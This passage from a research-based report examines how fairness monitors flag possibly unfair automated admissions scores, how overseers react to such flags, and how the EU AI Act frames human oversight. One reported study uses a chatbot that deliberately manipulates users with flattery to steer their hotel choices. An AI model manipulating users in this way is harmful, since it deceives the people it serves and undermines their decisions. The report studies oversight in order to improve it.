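| Rereads the files and finds ten qualified women | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Rejects ten of the admitted men at random | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The last three rows all produce a gap of zero, so the monitor can't distinguish between them. Rereading the files corrects ten mistakes. Admitting women at random corrects two and makes eight new ones. Rejecting men at random also corrects two, but it turns away eight qualified men.

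People who are shown their own bias seem drawn to the easier ways of correcting it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, most people who saw only their rates changed how many they picked, not how they judged. The Italian teachers closed part of the gap by lowering native students' grades. Some of those grades may have been too generous, but the teachers had learned nothing about any particular student.

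The example also assumes that men and women are equally likely to be qualified. Yang and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by choosing profiles so that the same share of each group really had high incomes or were poor credit risks. If the shares differ, an overseer can equalise her rates only by making mistakes. Unica's ten-point gap could also be chance, like the identical gap at the firm that interviewed 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, in which case correcting for it would create a bias she didn't have.

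Once the gap is zero, Unica also has less reason to look at the files. But if she picked the ten women at random, she would still have rejected 14 qualified women.

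## What should a flag say, and when should it appear?

A flag on a single file gives Unica a particular applicant to reconsider, which her own admission rates can't do. Its designer has to choose the wording, when the flag appears, what evidence to show beside it and how many flags to raise. Researchers have tested most of these choices with other kinds of advice, in settings from crisis calls to hotel bookings. None of the experiments below used fairness flags, so applying their results to monitors is an inference.

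### Flag or recommendation

A monitor could tell Unica to admit Alexa, or it could only describe a possible problem with her score. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how much this difference matters. They recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly varied in whether they described him as African American or white, and in whether they indicated that he was Muslim.

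One group decided without AI. The others got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw it as a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and saw no flag when the model would have recommended medical help.

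The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A figure above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for African American men than for white men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Participants | Man in the summary | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
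| Clinicians | African American | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African American | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, they would call for about 40 percent of African American men in the same situation. Biased recommendations produced gaps of this kind among both clinicians and non-experts, but biased flags produced no significant gaps.

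The flags did no detectable harm because people mostly ignored them. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.8, and the odds for a non-expert by 3.8. A biased flag had no detectable influence on either group (odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.99). Unbiased flags multiplied clinicians' odds by 1.57 but had no significant effect on non-experts. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians dismissed the biased flags because they pointed to calling the police more often than seemed reasonable.

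The evidence that flags removed the racial gap is weaker than the table suggests. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, which is not in the paper, the effect of religion was 2.2 standard errors smaller with flags than with recommendations for clinicians and 3.0 smaller for non-experts. The effect of race was only 1.2 and 1.8 smaller, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The two styles also differed in more than wording, since people who got recommendations saw advice on every call, while people who got flags saw nothing on calls the model classified as safe. The experiment measured only whether decisions varied with race and religion, not whether they were right.

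The flag in this experiment described a danger posed by a person and came from the biased system itself, so it resembles the output of Unica's scoring program more than a warning from her monitor. As Nadis reports in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (2022), Adam suggests that hiring software could flag a "possible lack of experience" in a file instead of telling an employer to reject the applicant. That seems sensible for the scoring program. For the monitor, a flag that people ignore would protect Alexa's competitors from false alarms but would not help Alexa. A program that displays "reject" should not be paired with a monitor that displays only a mild description, because Unica would probably side with the program.

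A monitor could also leave out the verdict and show only the evidence. Unlike recommendations, this design didn't lower people's thresholds in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, and it produced the largest improvement in sensitivity between the practice rounds and the test. It also took longer, which would add about 45 minutes over the 135 flags in the earlier example. But a monitor can't remove its verdict completely, because Unica knows it shows her only the files it found suspicious.

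### Before or after the overseer decides

People may do better if they think about a case before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

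Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs: they had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs did about equally well. When the AI was wrong, 64 percent of answers repeated its mistake if people had seen the suggestion immediately, compared with 48 percent with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8 percent with immediate suggestions, 27 percent with the forcing designs, and 49 percent with no AI.

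Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57 percent) and without them (56 percent). The averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67 percent) than without it (about 72 percent). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also makes the point that such designs reduce reliance on correct advice.

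Forcing people to think first gained 19 points when the advice was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so it helps overall only if more than about one piece of advice in five is wrong. In the earlier example, about 70 percent of the monitor's flags were wrong. The gain and loss were measured on meal photographs and won't be the same in admissions, but an overseer should still gain more from thinking first when more of the flags are wrong.

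Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust and preference ratings weren't significantly lower. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports a prediction that professionals in high-stakes work will tolerate such interruptions better than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems.

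Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only people high in this trait got significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. At finding the ingredient alone, people high in the trait gained 21 points and people low in it gained 17. If fairness flags work similarly, most overseers would gain something from an interruption that makes them doubt a flag, and fewer would gain from one that relies on them to work out the right decision.

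If the advice is good, its timing seems to matter less, and showing it first may even be better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75 percent on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 85 percent when they saw an AI's opinion before forming their own, and 82 percent when they saw it afterwards. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, people who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so starting from its answer carried little risk. The risk is greater for an overseer whose monitor raises mostly false alarms.

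Time pressure also favours early advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which showing AI recommendations before a first decision gave a better balance of accuracy and speed under time pressure. It also cites an experiment in which people were more likely to move away from wrong predictions when they had more time. So an organisation that asks overseers to decide first but gives them a minute per file may slow them down without getting them to think more carefully.

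With a fairness monitor, Unica can't easily judge a file before she knows it was flagged, because the flag is often the reason she opens it. To hide the flags from her, the university would have to mix flagged files with unflagged ones. Adding an equal number of unflagged files would increase her reading from 135 files to 270, and only one or two of the added files would be unfair.

A simpler version would show her Alexa's file beside her counterpart's, without either score, and ask whether the two should score about the same. If she says yes and then sees that the program scored them far apart, she has her own reason to doubt the program. If she says the better university should count for a lot, she has considered the justification before the monitor could influence her. Some pairs would need nearly equal scores, or she would soon learn to expect a large gap every time. Nobody seems to have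 tested this design.

### Warning people at the right moment

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a program closer to a fairness monitor, which watches another AI and warns the person using it. The researchers had 150 people complete tasks, such as choosing a hotel, with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics like flattery. Some received a briefing on these tactics beforehand, and others received a warning during the conversation when the program detected one.

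People followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time without help and 53.7 percent of the time with warnings they could dismiss. Half of the people without help chose a lower-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got these warnings. Compliance was about 60 percent among people who were briefed beforehand, a reduction that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

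The warnings didn't make people better at recognising manipulation. Across all groups, 80 percent of participants never marked any message as manipulative. As with the gendered highlights on biographies, people may have become warier in general rather than more discerning. The experiment counted how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so we can't tell whether the warnings would also have put them off good ones. With about 30 people per group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

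This suggests that Unica should see a flag beside Alexa's file while the decision is still open, rather than in a weekly summary or a training course. She can still decide first if the flag appears after she records her view and before the rejection goes out.

### What evidence to show

A flag on one applicant should show the counterpart's file and the direction and size of the gap. The monitor's score alone doesn't give the direction. The size is easier to judge in points, shown next to the permitted gap, than as a ratio.

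Unica also needs to know whether the flag could change the outcome, and Eugene's flag could not. The software could send flags like that one to the people who maintain the program, who need to know about every broken rule, and show Unica only the flags that could change a decision.

A proxy is harder to present. The flag should describe the two universities in front of Unica, since some participants in the loan experiment forgot a separate list of colleges. But mentioning race early could make her more willing to overturn the score regardless of what the file contains, much as the gendered highlights did with the biographies. It seems better to let her first judge whether the universities differ in a way that matters, and then show her who attends them.

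When a flag concerns one applicant, the gap is known but it is uncertain whether the gap is justified, so a label such as "97% confident" would be misleading. When a flag concerns a group, the gap itself is uncertain. A flag about the firm that interviewed 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women should give the plausible range for the gap, from 22 points in the men's favour to 2 points in the women's.

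A monitor can also show how often its flags are wrong. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment in which seeing a model's confidence helped people estimating house prices trust it by the right amount. The wording also matters, according to Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They gave participants in a medical task the AI's error rate, worded as either its accuracy or its risk of error, and they conclude that users need to hear about the risk. "Seven in ten flags are wrong" may therefore make Unica more cautious than "three in ten flags are right", although it could also lead her to dismiss Alexa's flag without checking.

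Longer explanations don't seem to help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding analysis written by a language model to the AI's advice did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

### How many flags to raise

If the monitor rarely raises flags, most unfair decisions will go uncorrected, but if it raises too many, an overseer will tire of them. The right number depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how much time is available for review.

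Suppose that missing an unfair decision does harm *M*, overturning a fair one does harm *W*, and reviewing a file costs *r*. Chen, the careful overseer in the earlier example, upholds 70 percent of correct flags and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the probability that a decision is unfair is *p*, the expected gain from flagging it to him is

gain = 0.7 × *p* × *M* − 0.2 × (1 − *p*) × *W* − *r*

The flag is worth raising if this is positive, which means that

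*p* > (0.2*W* + *r*) ÷ (0.7*M* + 0.2*W*)

If missing an unfair decision and overturning a fair one are equally bad, and the burden of a review is a tenth as bad as either, the monitor should flag only decisions that have at least a 33 percent chance of being unfair. If missing an unfair decision is five times as bad as overturning a fair one, the threshold drops to about 8 percent. It also falls as overseers get better at dismissing wrong flags, so the monitor can flag more decisions once they are trained to do so.

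The time available for review can set a stricter limit. The table shows how the example monitor performs at different thresholds, with sensitivity fixed at 2.12 and each review taking 15 minutes. As before, 50 of the 1,000 decisions are unfair.

| Fair decisions flagged | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 235 | 45 | 19% | 59 hours |
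| 10% | 135 | 40 | 30% | 34 hours |
| 2% | 45 | 26 | 58% | 11 hours |

Suppose Unica has only 11 hours. With the middle threshold, she could review 45 of the 135 flags, and if she picked them at random, about 13 would be correct. With the strictest threshold, she would see 26 correct flags in the same time. She would probably also take the flags more seriously, because more than half of them would be correct.

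However, the strictest threshold leaves nearly half of the unfair decisions without a flag, and overseers may check those less carefully. By the earlier rough estimate based on mammogram readers, a monitor stops helping when it flags fewer than about 35 percent of unfair decisions. If this monitor flagged only 1 percent of fair decisions, it would flag 42 percent of unfair ones, which is uncomfortably close to that point. If the university only has time to review the flags from a threshold that strict, it needs more overseers or a more accurate monitor.

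### What to show when the monitor finds nothing

The easiest design is to show nothing on unflagged files, but people can draw conclusions from a missing flag, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. In the crisis-call experiment, a missing flag stood for advice to send medical help, although the screen didn't show this.

A green tick or the word "fair" would be worse, because it would look like proof of fairness, an impression Biewer and colleagues warn against. An accurate message would be: "We compared this score with those of similar imaginary applicants and found no gap above the limit. We did not check whether the grades or test marks are biased."

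Unica would see this message on 865 of every 1,000 files, though, and would soon stop reading it. It would probably help more if it appeared once, at the top of her list, with an estimate of how many unfair decisions the monitor misses. A neutral label such as "no comparison found" could replace the tick beside each unflagged file. These suggestions follow from the mammogram result and the research on alert fatigue, but there seems to be no experiment comparing ways of showing that a file has no flag.

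### Adding friction on purpose

Some researchers want software to make it harder for people to agree with it. In the philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish between people who follow a system without looking at evidence against it and people who see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They consider the second group's behaviour worse, because these people have handed over a judgement that was theirs to make. They propose two tools for restoring that judgement.

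A reflection machine displays questions about automated advice, such as why the system gave it and which facts the system may have overlooked. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the advice, such as a possible flaw in the data behind it or evidence for a different conclusion. For example, when a medical system suggests one diagnosis, a defeater might display laboratory results that fit another.

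A fairness flag is a defeater, since Alexa's counterpart is evidence against Alexa's score. The flag can also be wrong, so it may need a defeater too. The monitor could show Unica the strongest reason to keep the score, such as a record that graduates of Alexa's university have often struggled on the course. It could also tell her if that record is unreliable.

Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that people might trust the reflection machine too much, but they think this is less likely than with other software because it presents questions instead of facts. That is doubtful for fairness. The question "Have you considered that most students at this university are people of colour?" steers Unica almost as firmly as a recommendation would. Jovchevski and colleagues also concede that friction suits only decisions that allow some time for thought, and that people will ignore defeaters if there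 are too many.

They also concede that people may start clicking through mandatory reflection without thinking. They propose software that adapts its questions to the case and asks follow-up questions that users can't predict. This may help, but it makes every review longer, and an overseer with 135 flags has good reason to find the quickest acceptable answer. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give language models, cites work in which forcing designs made automation bias or alert fatigue worse. It is also hard to know when people have stopped thinking, and Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is currently no simple method to assess this.

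Experiments on friction have had mixed results, and the kind of question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although users considered them more helpful. Combining the two seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. *First Impressions* also cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

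In *AI Watchdog*, requiring a written reply to each warning brought no detectable benefit. Compliance with the chatbot was 63.0 percent with the required reply and 53.7 percent without it. The difference wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the reply did harm. The researchers speculate that writing the reply used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message. They also cite an earlier study in which forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI on people's decisions.

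Friction may change what people look for before it changes their conclusions. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, an experiment without AI, police professionals read brief prompts to focus on the evidence or to try to disprove their own theory. The prompts didn't directly reduce bias in their judgments of the case, but did make the next investigative steps they proposed more objective. A question on Alexa's flag might similarly lead Unica to look up the two universities, which was the step that mattered in her case.

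### Rewriting Alexa's flag

Suppose the cut-off is 60 points, Alexa scored 52, her counterpart scored 67, and the rule permits a gap of 5. These figures are invented. A poor flag might read:

> **Unfair decision detected.** Fairness score: −2. Confidence: 97%. Recommended action: admit. Click to accept, or enter a reason to dismiss.

A better one would have two steps. Unica would first see the two files without names or scores:

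> These applicants have the same grade average and test mark. One attended a university ranked one place above the other's. Should they score about the same?

After she answered, the rest would appear:

> **Possible unequal treatment.** Alexa scored 52 and will be rejected because the cut-off is 60. If she had attended the university ranked one place lower, the program would have given her 67 and she would have passed. The 15-point gap exceeds the 5 points our rule allows for files this similar. This comparison does not show whether the universities differ in a way that justifies the gap, and in past reviews, seven in ten flags turned out to be wrong. Most students are people of colour at Alexa's university but not at the other. What assumption about these two universities is behind the gap? You can keep the score or change it.

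The table links each change to the finding behind it.

| Change | Finding |
|---|---|
| Unica judges the files before she sees the scores | People in the study by Buçinca and colleagues repeated fewer AI mistakes when they had to stop and think |
| A description replaces "admit" | Participants in the study by Adam and colleagues followed biased recommendations but not biased flags |
| The flag shows the direction and consequence of the gap | A negative score alone looks the same for Alexa, John and Eugene |
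| The flag includes a record of errors, not a confidence score | Vicente and Matute recommend informing people about the risk of error |
| Facts about the two universities appear late and in place | Goyal and colleagues' participants forgot a separate list, and signs of bias made Schoeffer and colleagues' participants override correct advice too |
| One question about assumptions, with no essay | Ghosh and colleagues found that this kind of question worked best, and a required written reply in *AI Watchdog* had no detectable benefit |
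| Keeping and changing the score take equal effort | Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took more work |

The last change corrects a bias that designers can easily introduce by accident. Accepting the poor flag takes one click, but dismissing it requires a written reason, so a tired overseer would accept it. If the university instead required a written reason only for changing a score, she would tend to leave rejections alone.

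The university could include the seven-in-ten figure only if it had checked enough past flags to know it. It would also have to find out who attends each university, which Unica did herself in the original case. A monitor that lacks this information should leave the line out, because a guess about a proxy could create the suspicion that the rest of the message is meant to limit.

Two prompts may work no better than one, so the benefits of all these changes may not add up. The better flag also takes longer to read, and it is mild enough that some overseers may ignore it, as the non-experts ignored the flags on crisis calls. The university could compare the two versions by giving each to half of its overseers and including some flags it knows are wrong. The better version should lead them to dismiss more wrong flags without dismissing more correct ones.

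## What must an organisation do for a monitor to support human judgement?

Even a well-designed flag on Alexa's file is useless if Unica's correction never reaches the people who send out the offers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she has power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They didn't test this list on overseers, but it helps to separate what a monitor can contribute from what the university has to provide.

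### What Unica needs besides the monitor

Unica has power if her decision changes what happens to Alexa. In admissions, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can override a score and report the problem to the program's supplier. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an office that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. A monitor can help by raising its flag before the rejection goes out, but it can't give Unica authority. If the university has already filled every place by the time she reviews the flags, overturning Alexa's score won't get Alexa in.

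The monitor helps Unica most by giving her access to facts, because she would never have found Alexa's counterpart by herself. But she also needs to know how graduates of the two universities have done on the course, and what the university accepts as a justification for a gap. Only her employer can supply this information.

Sterz and colleagues also suggest a tool that picks out applicants whom the program obviously treated fairly, so the overseer has fewer files to read. Unica's monitor can't do this, because a missing flag isn't proof of fairness. The university therefore shouldn't take unflagged files off her list.

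Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The monitor in the earlier example cuts the number of files Unica reads from 1,000 to 135, but about 70 percent of those are false alarms, and reading them is tedious too. The university can limit how many flags she handles in a day and give her other work in between. It can also avoid counting how many files she closes, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

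As an example of bad intentions, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist overseer who deliberately overrides the admissions program when it ranks people of colour highly. A monitor wouldn't stop him, and he could accept only the flags that suited him. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Someone who has to reduce unfairness and also invite only the best candidates can't easily do both when the fairer choice looks like the weaker candidate. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, many professionals put their employer's interests first. The university could give the job to someone who isn't responsible for the intake's average test mark, though that person might know less about the course.

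On this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks one isn't to blame for the unfair decisions she lets through. But Gaube and colleagues note that organisations sometimes make overseers scapegoats for design failures. A monitor could make this easier, because its log would record that a warning appeared on Alexa's file but might not record that Unica had only one minute to deal with it.

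### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists software that determines access to education as high-risk, so Unica's scoring program would normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

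The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the organisation using such a system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules match three of the four conditions fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about intentions, because the law regulates what people do. They also note that Article 14 lists understanding a system's output but not its input. This omission matters for fairness because the grades that go into a program may already be biased.

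Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how its system performs after the sale, and Article 26 requires the deployer to watch for problems and report them. A vendor would therefore depend partly on the university's records to learn that its program is unfair. A 2026 amendment to the Act removed the provider's duty to follow a Commission template for its monitoring plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

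The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

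Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. It adds that a system already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A private university that bought its scoring program in 2027 and left it unchanged might never have to comply with Article 14.

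The amendment does let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The university could use this permission to check whether the program disadvantages people of colour, although it would still need applicants' data.

European data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision rested decisively on an automated score, even if a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated in this sense even when the provider and the deployer have met the AI Act's oversight duties. If Unica accepted nearly every score, a court might therefore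 decide that the program was making the decisions.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat a notice in the instructions as enough to meet the awareness duty. They also think the duty falls partly on the wrong party, because the Act explicitly places it on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. They argue that courts should read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. Even then, a duty limited to awareness would leave out useful measures such as lightening workloads, which can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

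A breach would also be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that a court could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider had failed. But a single decision rarely shows that the bias occurred, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much.

Skitka's flight simulator study partly supports their doubts, because training students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. If this carries over, awareness training would help Unica question a wrong flag but not notice a problem in an unflagged file.

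There is a reasonable case for the Act's approach, much of it from Laux and Ruschemeier. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and how to reduce it, so a law that prescribed a remedy could easily prescribe the wrong one. Strong measures against the bias could also make overseers reject good advice. The Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate some human errors to keep decisions in human hands. Sterz and colleagues add that vague wording has advantages, because oversight that is sufficient for one system may not be for another.

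The awareness duty is also only one item under a general requirement that oversight be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier favour a reading on which a provider whose notice changed nobody's behaviour would not have done enough. This seems the best reading, but it strengthens the Act only if somebody measures whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. They say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would require anything so expensive.

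A monitor that checks Unica's own decisions might avoid these duties. Article 6 exempts some systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and the provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can rely too much on a system meant only to support them.

### When oversight becomes a box to tick

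*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or the organisation can run a study in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers catch.

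Ada, the invented overseer who accepts every flag, could pass the checklist by attending the course on automation bias, signing a form to say she understood it, and having a working stop button on her desk. Langer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but note that studies take a lot of resources and research expertise and that results may not transfer between workplaces. They suggest using a study when the checklist gives an unclear result. But Ada's result would look clear, so she would not be studied. A small test of every overseer therefore seems safer than a large one reserved for doubtful cases.

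Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Research on software developers suggests that fairness tools can encourage this. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Agathe Balayn and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to build a model and found that fairness toolkits could have both good and bad effects on their work. The "checkbox culture" of the title is the worst case, in which developers run the toolkit's metrics and consider fairness dealt with. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because developers choose and build models while overseers judge individual cases.

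Paperwork can still help if people use it to look for gaps in oversight. Gaube and colleagues designed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on a hiring system that scores recorded interviews. Filling it in exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave problems to the other.

### Measuring whether it works

Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer knows enough if she knows what she needs to achieve her objectives. That is sensible, but nobody can confirm this from a job description, so the university has to look at her results.

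The university can start by planting files whose scores it already knows to be fair or unfair. Airport security software similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A planted file with an unfair score and no flag shows whether Unica misses what the monitor misses. One with a fair score and a wrong flag shows whether she accepts bad advice. The university also needs unfair scores with correct flags and fair scores without flags, to distinguish good judgement from a general readiness to object.

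With 50 planted files of one kind, the university can estimate an overseer's success rate to within about 14 percentage points, and with 20 to within about 22. These margins are too wide to rank overseers reliably, so the university would do better to combine their results. It should also spread the planted files out, because adding 50 unfair files to a batch of 1,000 that already contains 50 would nearly double the share of unfair decisions and could make the overseer more suspicious than usual. Planted files test only whether she detects breaches of the university's own rule, since people often disagree about whether other decisions are unfair.

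The next step is to have somebody else review a random sample of unflagged decisions without seeing the monitor's output. In the earlier example, 10 of the 865 unflagged decisions are unfair. A sample of 100 has about a 29 percent chance of including none of them, so finding none doesn't prove that the monitor caught every unfair decision. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result would be compatible with up to about 24 unfair decisions among the 865.

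Even so, a clean sample would be informative. The monitor correctly flagged 40 unfair decisions, so even if it missed 24, it caught more than 60 percent. A rough estimate from the mammogram study is that a monitor does more harm than good if it catches less than 35 percent. Reviewing the sample would take about 25 hours at 15 minutes a file.

Finally, the university needs separate records of the flags that overseers uphold, the flags they reject and the unfair decisions that the monitor misses. This is what complete records would show for Chen, who checks every flag:

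| Chen's decisions | Unfair, according to a second review | Fair, according to a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Flag upheld | 28 | 19 |
| Flag rejected | 12 | 76 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 |

An ordinary log would show only that Chen upheld 47 flags and rejected 88. The second review shows where to act. If he rejects many correct flags, he may need more time or better evidence beside each flag. If he upholds many wrong ones, the flags may be too persuasive. A large number in the bottom left cell means the monitor needs improvement, and more training for Chen won't help.

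None of these records shows whether Chen would do better without the monitor. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, suggests comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, and comparing different interfaces. The university could test the monitor in the same way by hiding its flags for a random tenth of the files. A second reader would check the hidden flags before any letters went out, so that the experiment didn't harm applicants.

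### When to stop correcting cases one at a time

Suppose the program takes 15 points off all 60 applicants from Alexa's university for no good reason. The monitor flags 48 of them, and an overseer who upholds 70 percent of correct flags corrects the scores of about 34. The other 26 keep their unfair scores, and next year the program does the same to a new group. Repairing the program would help all 60 applicants and those who apply later.

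A shared cause is a better reason to intervene than the number of flags alone, since most flags in the earlier example were wrong. The university should count the flags that a second reviewer confirms and check whether they involve the same feature, such as a particular university or type of degree. If they do, it could suspend the affected applicants' scores and have people read their files. If the confirmed cases have no common cause, or the cause is too deep in the program to isolate, it may have to withdraw the whole program.

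Unica probably can't make that decision herself. In the hiring example by Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager can ignore the AI's score for one applicant whose recording is poor, while technicians and compliance officers can stop the AI altogether. She needs a way to reach people with that authority and a threshold agreed in advance. Otherwise, each of her reports may look like an isolated case.

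The university also needs a plan for what to do if the monitor shows that its program is unfair. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar noted that a "safe state" is hard to define for systems that don't operate in real time. A factory robot can stop, but if the university stops its program, 4,096 applicants still need an answer. Reading their files at 15 minutes each would take 1,024 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Without enough trained readers, the university would be tempted to keep using a program it knew was unfair.

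Human readers might also be less fair than the program. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, social workers treated Black children with below-average risk more fairly when they could see an algorithm's score. The university should test its readers on planted files too, before assuming that switching the program off will make admissions fairer.

The AI Act will eventually limit the university's discretion over part of this decision. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But this duty may not apply to a program that was on the market before December 2027. Its vendor would then have a reason to avoid a thorough repair, because a significant change to the design would bring the program under the high-risk rules for the first time.
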